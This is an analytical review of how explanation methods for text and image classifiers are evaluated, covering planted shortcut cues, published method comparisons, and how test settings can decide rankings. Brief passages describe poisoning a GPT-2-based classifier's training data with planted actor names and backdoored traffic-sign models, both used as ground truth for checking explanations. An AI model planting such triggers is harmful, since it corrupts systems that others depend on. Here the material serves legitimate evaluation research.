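In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews, a less extreme case than a special token that always fixes the label. They changed 72 of 24,862 training reviews (0.3%) so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. A classifier built on the language model GPT-2 still learned the pattern. Its accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name of the actor from the negative reviews.

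Eshuijs and colleagues then put either the planted name or a random name into the same positive reviews and compared the attribution scores. The random name is a useful control because a method that gives every name a high score would fail. LIME, with 3,000 samples, separated the two kinds of name about as well as their own method did, and better than integrated gradients. Their method left a larger gap between the average scores relative to the spread of the scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold for flagging suspicious words. The correct answer is also less certain in this test than in one with special tokens, because a name that changes some predictions may have little effect on others.

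Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to images, testing BayLIME on traffic-sign classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden patterns that force a wrong prediction. The average IoU between the highlighted area and the pattern was 0.385 for LIME and 0.406 for BayLIME on one attack, and 0.599 and 0.637 on another. These differences are small, but the pattern's location is a much firmer reference than an annotator's opinion.

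However, knowing where an object is does not always tell us which parts of it a classifier used. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) presents a test with circles, squares and triangles pasted onto crowded backgrounds. The classifiers were about 99% accurate, and the paper infers that they used the shapes. That seems right, but a classifier could tell a triangle from a circle by one corner. A heatmap that highlighted only that corner would be faithful but would lose points for missing the rest of the triangle.

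Planting a cue also requires training a new classifier, and the best settings for that classifier may not be best for the one in use. In experiments by Bastings and colleagues, gradient length found at least 99% of the planted tokens in seven of nine tests on BERT, but only about half of them in six of nine tests on an LSTM. Two classifiers of the same design should differ less than that, but the size of the difference is unknown.

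Making a known change to the text allows explanations to be tested without retraining the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) proposes taking sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and pairing each with a copy that omits that word. If a sentence had two such words, the remaining one would still carry the sentiment. The paper applies this to features inside a language model, where a low faithfulness score on ordinary text could mean either that the explanations are poor or that the test can't identify good ones. If the score is also low for these pairs, the test itself becomes suspect. The same pairs could help someone choose settings for LIME or occlusion, provided that deleting the word changes the classifier's output. The list reflects people's ideas about sentiment, so it won't reveal a cue that nobody thought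 to include.

### One planted word and evidence spread over a passage

The main objection to choosing settings with a planted word is that real evidence may be spread over a whole passage. In the earlier 510-word example, 50 samples were enough for one dominant word but far too few for 40 weak ones. A user who tuned the sample count on a single planted word could easily set it far too low.

The results from Bastings and colleagues support this concern. On IMDB with BERT, a setting of 100 samples finds 91% of single planted tokens but only 44% of the tokens in ordered pairs. Gradient × input always identified a single planted token in an LSTM but found only 35% of the tokens in one of the two-token tests on IMDB. They conclude that success with one token doesn't show that a method will find more complex cues. A pair of tokens is still much simpler than an argument that runs through several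 sentences.

Span size has the same problem. If one planted word in the middle of a text alone determines the label, occlusion gives it the highest score with either a one-word or a five-word mask, so the test doesn't show which span is better. Planting two different tokens side by side, either of which is enough to determine the label, would show a difference, because only the longer mask would find them, as with "superb, brilliant" earlier. LIME with a wide kernel could find them even at opposite ends of a review, because it often hides both at once.

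A user can therefore make the test more realistic by planting several types of cue, including repeated evidence and groups of words that each have a small effect. These should resemble the cues the classifier is likely to use, so the user needs some idea of how it works before seeing any explanation. If different cues favour different settings, the single-word test is the most relevant for an auditor looking for one forbidden word, such as a person's name. The tests with spread or repeated cues are more relevant for long reviews with redundant praise.

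## When a comparison between explanation methods can be trusted

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), a study that included interviews with data scientists, 84% of participants reported encountering such disagreements in their daily work. Published comparisons of methods should help them decide which explanation to believe, but each row of a comparison scores one method at one choice of settings, and the score also depends on the test's settings. A method can rank first because the other methods had poor settings or because the test happened to suit it.

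### MaRC on film reviews

Brinner and Zarrieß list most of their settings in an appendix, so their comparison is a good one to check. They tested occlusion, LIME, Shapley value sampling and three gradient methods against their own method, MaRC (Mask-based Rationale Creation). They used the densely annotated film reviews from ERASER and a BERT classifier with 96.5% accuracy.

MaRC gives every word a mask value between 0 and 1, which fixes how far a padding token replaces the word. It then follows the classifier's gradient to adjust all the mask values towards four goals:

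1. The classifier is confident in the label when it sees the masked text.
2. It is not confident in the label when it sees only what the mask hides.
3. The mask keeps few words.
4. Neighbouring words have similar mask values.

MaRC includes smoothing to meet the fourth goal. It uses the formula described earlier for a classifier that selects its own rationales. A larger σ in this formula spreads each word's value further, and MaRC's objective rewards large values of σ.

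The table gives the results. Saliency is the plain gradient. Gradient methods return several numbers per word. Brinner and Zarrieß combined these either by adding them with their signs or by taking the length of the vector they form, which ignores signs.

| Method | Token F1 | mAP | IoU F1 | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.469 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
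| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.448 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.380 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.439 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| Integrated gradients, sum | 0.431 | 0.381 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.428 | 0.369 | 0.036 | 0.122 | 0.274 |
| Gradient × input, sum | 0.425 | 0.340 | 0.084 | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.436 | 0.396 | 0.040 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
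| Saliency, sum | 0.425 | 0.340 | 0.076 | 0.260 | 0.246 |
| Saliency, length | 0.435 | 0.392 | 0.040 | 0.132 | 0.287 |

The sign of Shapley sampling's sufficiency score is uncertain, but it is the best score in the column either way.

MaRC leads on all three agreement scores. Shapley sampling leads on both faithfulness scores, which average over 19 selection sizes from 5% to 95% of the words, and its margin on comprehensiveness is wide. Occlusion also beats MaRC on sufficiency, and summed integrated gradients beat it on comprehensiveness.

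Brinner and Zarrieß consider Shapley sampling's lead unsurprising because the method adds words one at a time and records the change in output, which is close to what the faithfulness tests do. This is a fair point, but it also applies to MaRC, whose first two goals are nearly the same as sufficiency and comprehensiveness. MaRC and the tests also both remove words by replacing them with padding tokens.

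### Settings and query budgets

The perturbation-based methods had very different numbers of queries to work with. Brinner and Zarrieß split reviews longer than BERT's limit of about 510 tokens into overlapping segments. These are estimates for one full segment, assuming that occlusion moved its mask one token at a time:

| Method | Settings | Queries per segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 50 samples, several tokens hidden together | 50 |
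| Occlusion | Mask of five tokens | 507 |
| Shapley value sampling | 25 random orders, single tokens | 12,750 |

Occlusion needs one query for each of the 506 mask positions and one for the unmasked text. Shapley sampling needs a query for each of 510 tokens in each of 25 orders, which is 255 times as many queries as LIME uses. MaRC needs hundreds of forward passes and gradient evaluations, which take two to three minutes per review.

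LIME's 50 samples are far too few to determine 510 scores. For each sample, LIME picked between 5% and 13% of the tokens at random and hid each one along with the next three, which hides roughly 19% to 43% of the segment after allowing for overlaps. Hiding tokens in groups of four probably makes the scores smoother, but it can't make up for the missing samples. LIME's comprehensiveness of 0.496 is surprisingly good for so few samples, so its explanations were clearly not just noise. Even so, this row is weak evidence of how well LIME could perform with 5,000 samples.

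Brinner and Zarrieß chose the five-token mask for occlusion because it gave a higher IoU F1. They chose MaRC's settings by how coherent the explanations looked on validation reviews, because no validation set had rationales as dense as those in the test set. Both choices favour explanations that resemble human rationales, so MaRC was tuned too.

Brinner and Zarrieß used a kernel regression to predict what percentage of words to select in each review, based on the percentage that scored above 0.1. Because only 200 reviews were densely annotated, they used a leave-one-out scheme, fitting the regression for each review on the other 199 test reviews. No review's own rationale affected its selection length, but a user without such annotations couldn't repeat the procedure.

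The same rule can suit one method better than another. MaRC's mask values lie between 0 and 1, so the share above 0.1 can differ a lot between reviews. Shapley scores add up to the change in a probability, so usually only a handful of 510 tokens can exceed 0.1. Unless Brinner and Zarrieß rescaled the scores first, the regression had much less information for Shapley sampling than for MaRC. Average precision doesn't require selecting tokens, and MaRC leads the next-best method by only 0.021 on that measure, compared with 0.037 on token F1.

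### Does MaRC's lead hold up?

Brinner and Zarrieß defend their comparison by pointing out that they set up the other methods to do well on IoU F1, for example by using longer masks for occlusion and LIME. This makes MaRC's lead more convincing, because if a method loses on a score despite having settings that favour it on that score, the settings can't explain the loss.

The defence is good for occlusion, although results for several mask lengths would strengthen it. The annotators marked nearly a third of the text, so masks of nine or fifteen tokens might have matched their passages better than masks of five.

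The defence doesn't cover the gradient methods or Shapley sampling, which had no comparable smoothing. Averaging each gradient score with its neighbours would have taken no extra queries. Occlusion's IoU F1 of 0.125, compared with at most 0.084 for the gradient methods, may therefore be due more to the five-token mask than to occlusion itself.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much smoothing can matter. Brinner and Zarrieß ran MaRC again without the reward for large σ:

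| Version of MaRC | Token F1 | mAP | IoU F1 | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0.473 | 0.469 | 0.163 | 0.518 |
| Without the reward for large σ | 0.447 | 0.425 | 0.091 | 0.535 |

Without the reward for smoothing, MaRC's IoU F1 fell by almost half, while its comprehensiveness rose slightly. It would have ranked behind occlusion on IoU F1, and behind both occlusion and Shapley sampling on average precision. This version still includes some smoothing, because σ starts at 2 and each word influences its neighbours. Since smoothing nearly doubled MaRC's IoU F1, it might also improve the gradient methods' scores considerably.

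MaRC's lead on token F1 is more secure. It still ranks first without the reward, and the full version's lead is probably too large to be chance. Brinner and Zarrieß give no confidence intervals, but if token F1 has a standard deviation of 0.20 between reviews, and two methods' scores on the same review have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two methods over 200 reviews would be about 0.009. MaRC's lead of 0.037 over the next-best method would then be about four standard errors.

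The other nine rows span a range of 0.011, little more than one standard error. Their order also changes with the measure. Occlusion is first among them on average precision and IoU F1 but fourth on token F1, behind LIME and two gradient methods. So the comparison gives reasonable evidence that MaRC agrees best with these annotations, but very little evidence about which method comes second.

### The score for highlighting everything

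MaRC's token F1 of 0.473 is about the same as the score for highlighting every word. That baseline is about 0.48 at the average density of the rationales, but averaging F1 review by review can lower it. If the share of words marked in the rationales had a standard deviation of 0.15 across reviews, the baseline would be about 0.46, and with 0.20 it would be about 0.44. It would fall to 0.43, the score of most of the competing methods, only if the standard deviation were about 0.23, which is a large spread for an average share of 0.31. MaRC may therefore be slightly above the baseline, but the competing methods are probably at or below it.

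The rival methods found marked words more often than chance. If the regression selected about as many words as the annotators marked, a random choice of that many words would have a token F1 of only 0.31. But highlighting the whole review would have given a higher token F1 than the rival methods did.

Average precision is clearer here because random scores would get about 0.32. MaRC is 0.15 above that level and occlusion 0.13. Summed saliency and summed gradient × input, at 0.340, are barely above it.

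### LIME-LLM and a LIME that scored below chance

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of LIME in which a large language model replaces the hidden words, so that the classifier always receives fluent text. For each explanation, the language model produces 20 perturbed copies of the text, 10 with replacements that should preserve the predicted label and 10 with replacements that should change it.

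They tested the method on 50 texts from each of three datasets, using BERT classifiers. They measured agreement with human rationales by ROC-AUC and by PR-AUC, which is essentially average precision. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores give an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

| Method | SST-2, ROC | SST-2, PR | HateXplain, ROC | HateXplain, PR | CoLA, ROC | CoLA, PR |
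| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.210 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.483 | 0.579 | 0.491 | 0.540 | 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.299 | 0.480 | 0.312 | 0.391 | 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.425 | 0.627 | 0.485 | 0.598 | 0.457 |

Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding groups of words. LLiMe, an earlier method, has a language model paraphrase the text freely.

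LIME-LLM has the best ROC-AUC on all three datasets, but integrated gradients has the best PR-AUC on SST-2 and HateXplain, and LIME-LLM is third by PR-AUC on SST-2. The two measures can disagree because PR-AUC depends mostly on the top of the ranking, while ROC-AUC counts every pair of words equally. Suppose a 20-word text has two marked words. One explanation ranks them 1st and 12th, and another ranks them 4th and 5th. The first has the better average precision (0.58 against 0.33), and the second has the better ROC-AUC (0.83 against 0.72). Average precision matters more to someone who reads only the top few words.

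LIME's ROC-AUC of 0.255 on CoLA means that an unmarked word outranked a marked one about three times in four. A ranking with no signal would score near 0.5, so LIME's ranking contained a lot of information about the human rationales, but in reverse. This contradicts Mihaila and colleagues' explanation that deleting words from CoLA sentences, which were all ungrammatical to begin with, gives LIME no signal. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM.

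A simple mistake could produce this pattern if the software always explained the same class, such as "acceptable" for CoLA, "normal" for HateXplain and "positive" for SST-2. The CoLA test sentences were all unacceptable and the HateXplain posts were all hateful or offensive, so the mistake would reverse LIME's ranking on both. SST-2 had equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so the correct and reversed rankings would roughly cancel out and leave a score near 0.5. That matches all three results. The paper contains nothing to confirm this explanation, but until someone rules it out, the reported 135% improvement over LIME on CoLA means very little.

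The settings for LIME are also unclear. Mihaila and colleagues describe a kernel width of 0.75 as the default, but 0.75 is the multiplier in LIME's default for tabular data, and the text experiments described earlier used widths of 15 to 35. With a width of 0.75, a copy of the text missing half its words gets practically no weight if the software multiplies cosine distance by 100, and a weight of 0.86 if it doesn't. They also don't state LIME's sample count, but its scores varied by only about 0.003 over 30 random seeds, so sampling noise can't explain the poor results.

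The budgets are hard to compare because the methods use different resources. LIME-LLM needs only 20 classifier queries per text, but it also needs one call to a large language model, which returns about 1,800 tokens. It explained 150 texts in 58 minutes, or 23 seconds each. LLiMe made 3,550 calls and took 11 hours. It also failed to explain 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because of safety filters, so its scores on that dataset are based on only about seven explanations.

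Mihaila and colleagues also tuned the two methods unequally. They refined LIME-LLM's prompts on development texts with rationales but left LIME at what they took to be its default settings. LIME-LLM's masking targets words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. With 20 copies of a 20-word text, the regression can't determine every score, so the choice of words to mask could shape the explanation. Some of the agreement might therefore reflect which words the language model selects as important rather than which words the classifier uses.

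One way to check is to rerun the explanation methods after giving the classifier random weights. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) applied such a test to 14 methods on eight image datasets, and counted a method as failing if its scores before and after randomisation had a rank correlation above 0.2. One method, XRAI, passed on images of handwritten digits but failed on other datasets, so a pass on one dataset isn't enough. If LIME-LLM still agreed with human rationales when the classifier's weights were random, the agreement could not be evidence about the classifier.

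The origin of the SST-2 and CoLA rationales is uncertain. According to the main text, two people labelled the test sentences independently. According to an appendix, two people verified rationales that a language model had generated. Mihaila and colleagues chose a version of Claude to generate rationales, and LIME-LLM's main results use a later version. If the appendix is right, the rationales may favour LIME-LLM. HateXplain avoids this problem because it has its own human rationales.

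LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients also depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1, its ROC-AUC falls to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below integrated gradients on both. Fifty texts are too few to establish small differences between methods. If the difference in ROC-AUC between two methods had a standard deviation of 0.25 across texts, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.035, more than twice LIME-LLM's lead on SST-2. The published intervals for LIME reflect only variation across random seeds, and the other methods have no published intervals.

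### When the test's own settings decide the ranking

Faithfulness tests don't need human rationales, but they add settings of their own. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) lists four for images, including how many pixels to remove at each step and how to normalise the attribution scores. Two reasonable options for each would give 16 versions of the test.

These scores, where lower is better, show what can happen with pictures of handwritten digits when only the replacement changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores the pixels by passing the classifier's output back through the network layer by layer.

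| Method | Replacement with random noise | Replacement with blurring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. Both replacements are common in published work, so a researcher could pick either without arousing suspicion. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an attack on the evaluation, in which an attacker can search for the test settings that maximise either a favoured method's score or that score minus the combined scores of its rivals. An honest researcher could also get the same result by accident.

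One proposal is to rank the methods across many test settings to make manipulation harder. This helps, but the result still depends on which settings are included. If they included three slightly different kinds of noise and one kind of blurring, noise would count three times as much as blurring.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how often this kind of choice matters. They ranked five attribution methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 40 versions of the deletion test. The versions combined five replacements, four numbers of image regions and two classifiers. Removing the most influential regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first produced 23. For three of the methods, the order looked like this in four versions:

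| Replacement | Most influential removed first | Least influential removed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patches from training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Patches painted by a diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated gradients come either first or last, depending on the test. Blücher and colleagues trace much of this to how quickly the classifier loses confidence when regions disappear at random. Let R be its average output over a random removal, M the average when the most influential regions go first, and L the average when the least influential go first. A good explanation has a low M and a high L, so its improvements over random removal are

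R − M and L − R

If the replacement disrupts the classifier so much that R is only 0.2, the first improvement can't exceed 0.2, which makes it hard to tell good methods from bad ones, while the second can reach 0.8. With a gentler replacement and an R of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Adding the two improvements cancels R and gives L − M. With this combined score, the 40 versions produced only seven rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

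The same combination is possible for the film reviews. Removing the most influential words first corresponds to comprehensiveness, and removing the least influential first corresponds to sufficiency, because the top-scored words remain. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is therefore the text version of L − M, and random scores should get about zero. Shapley sampling scores at least 0.71, MaRC 0.49, summed integrated gradients 0.48, LIME 0.45 and occlusion 0.39. Summed saliency (−0.01) and summed gradient × input (0.01) do no better than random. MaRC and summed integrated gradients are almost equally faithful by this measure, although their agreement scores are very different. Nobody seems to have checked whether the combined score is as stable for text as for images.

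Blücher and colleagues also measured how much a method gains when its explanation and the test use the same replacement. Shapley values scored 0.47 with a matching replacement and 0.40 with the worst mismatch they tried. Even the lower score beat the 0.35 of LRP, the best other method. If the same holds for text, matching padding tokens alone wouldn't explain Shapley sampling's large lead on the film reviews.

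The results of Gevaert and colleagues are compatible with the finding that the replacement matters so much. On ImageNet, they found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between three replacements for scores on the most common deletion test, and they concluded that using several replacements is largely redundant. But they computed these correlations across images for each method and then averaged over methods, so a high correlation shows that images with high scores under one replacement tend to have high scores under another. The methods can still change rank if a new replacement raises all of one method's scores by a little more than another's.

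Their study supports caution about assuming that results will hold on new data. They compared DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, with DeepSHAP, a method built on it that requires more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most measures. On handwritten digits, it did worse on the majority of images by almost every measure.

Brinner and Zarrieß found similar reversals in a separate faithfulness test on ImageNet photographs. Occlusion ranked fourth of nine methods on comprehensiveness for ResNet-101 but last of eleven for a vision transformer. For images, they averaged the scores over four replacements for the removed pixels, so that no method would benefit from a replacement that suited it. For the film reviews, they used only padding as the replacement.

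Comparisons on text can also reach opposite conclusions. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) found that gradient-based methods did best overall. On Brinner and Zarrieß's film reviews, however, occlusion and Shapley sampling had better average precision than every gradient method. The studies differ in too many ways to count this as a contradiction. Atanasova and colleagues used three datasets and three types of classifier, and combined agreement with human rationales with several other properties. Their film reviews had the original sparse rationales, with about 56 marked tokens out of 835.

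The meaning of a raw agreement score also depends on the dataset. On average, annotators marked 5 of 27 tokens in Atanasova and colleagues' e-SNLI texts and 10 of about 20 in their tweets. Random rankings would get an average precision of roughly 0.07 on the film reviews, 0.28 on e-SNLI and 0.57 on the tweets. A method that scores 0.50 would therefore be excellent on the film reviews but worse than random on the tweets.

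### What a reliable comparison reports

A reliable comparison shows how each method's score changes with its settings. Suppose two invented methods get these IoU F1 scores, where the smoothing length is the mask span for occlusion and the width of a moving average for the gradient method:

| Smoothing length in words | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
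| Gradient method | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

A paper that used five-word masks for occlusion and no smoothing for the gradient method would report 0.13 for occlusion and 0.04 for the gradient method. The full curves show that most of this gap comes from the lack of smoothing.

Such curves can be practical to compute. With two full segments per review, running occlusion on the 200 film reviews with five different spans would take about a million queries, while the single row for Shapley sampling took about five million. When a full curve takes too much compute, every method, including the new one, should at least get the same number of trial settings, the same annotated texts for choosing among them, and the same held-out texts for the final score. If the new method's designers choose its settings by eye, they should choose the other methods' settings by eye too.

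Methods can be tuned equally without using the same number of queries. Occlusion with a fixed span gains nothing from more than about 507 queries per segment, while LIME can always use more samples. Plotting agreement against the number of queries would show how well each method can do with 500 queries and with 12,750. A comparison also needs to count gradient evaluations and language model calls separately and report the running time.

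Comparisons should also use the same binarisation rule for every method, and the rule shouldn't depend on the scale of the scores, such as selecting the top 30% of words rather than applying a threshold of 0.1. They should report average precision alongside token F1 and IoU F1, because it shows whether a method still leads when its scores aren't binarised. Faithfulness tests should similarly include several replacements and both orders of removal.

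Repeated runs should cover two sources of randomness. Rerunning LIME or Shapley sampling with new seeds shows how much the explanations vary for a fixed classifier. Retraining the classifier with new seeds shows whether the ranking of methods holds for more than one trained network. Atanasova and colleagues trained several copies of each classifier from different seeds, but used the copies to test whether networks that process a text similarly also get similar explanations.

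Neither kind of repetition shows how much the result depends on the choice of texts, so that needs its own interval. One way to compute it is to draw 200 reviews at random from the 200 in the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between two methods. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range of differences, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. Both methods should be scored on the same reviews in each draw, because some reviews are hard for every method. A paper that compares many methods should also correct for the number of comparisons, as Gevaert and colleagues did when they tested each method against random scores.

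Random scores are too easy to beat on IoU F1, so a comparison also needs smoothed random scores. Suppose an annotator marks six consecutive words in the middle of a 20-word sentence. Six words chosen at random count as finding this span less than 1% of the time. A random block of six consecutive words does so 20% of the time, although it contains no more information about the classifier. Smoothing random scores over the same span that each method uses, and selecting words by the same rule, shows what IoU F1 a method would get just for highlighting consecutive words.

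The matching control for token F1 is the score from selecting every word. Computing it review by review, as with the methods' own scores, removes the need to guess whether the baseline is 0.48 or 0.44.

Gevaert and colleagues suggest an edge detector as a stronger control for images, since it highlights outlines without using the classifier. For film reviews, a fixed list of sentiment words could serve as the control. It would probably agree fairly well with human rationales, and its scores would be the same for any classifier. An explanation method that agrees with the rationales no better than the list does may still be faithful, but its agreement is not evidence of that.
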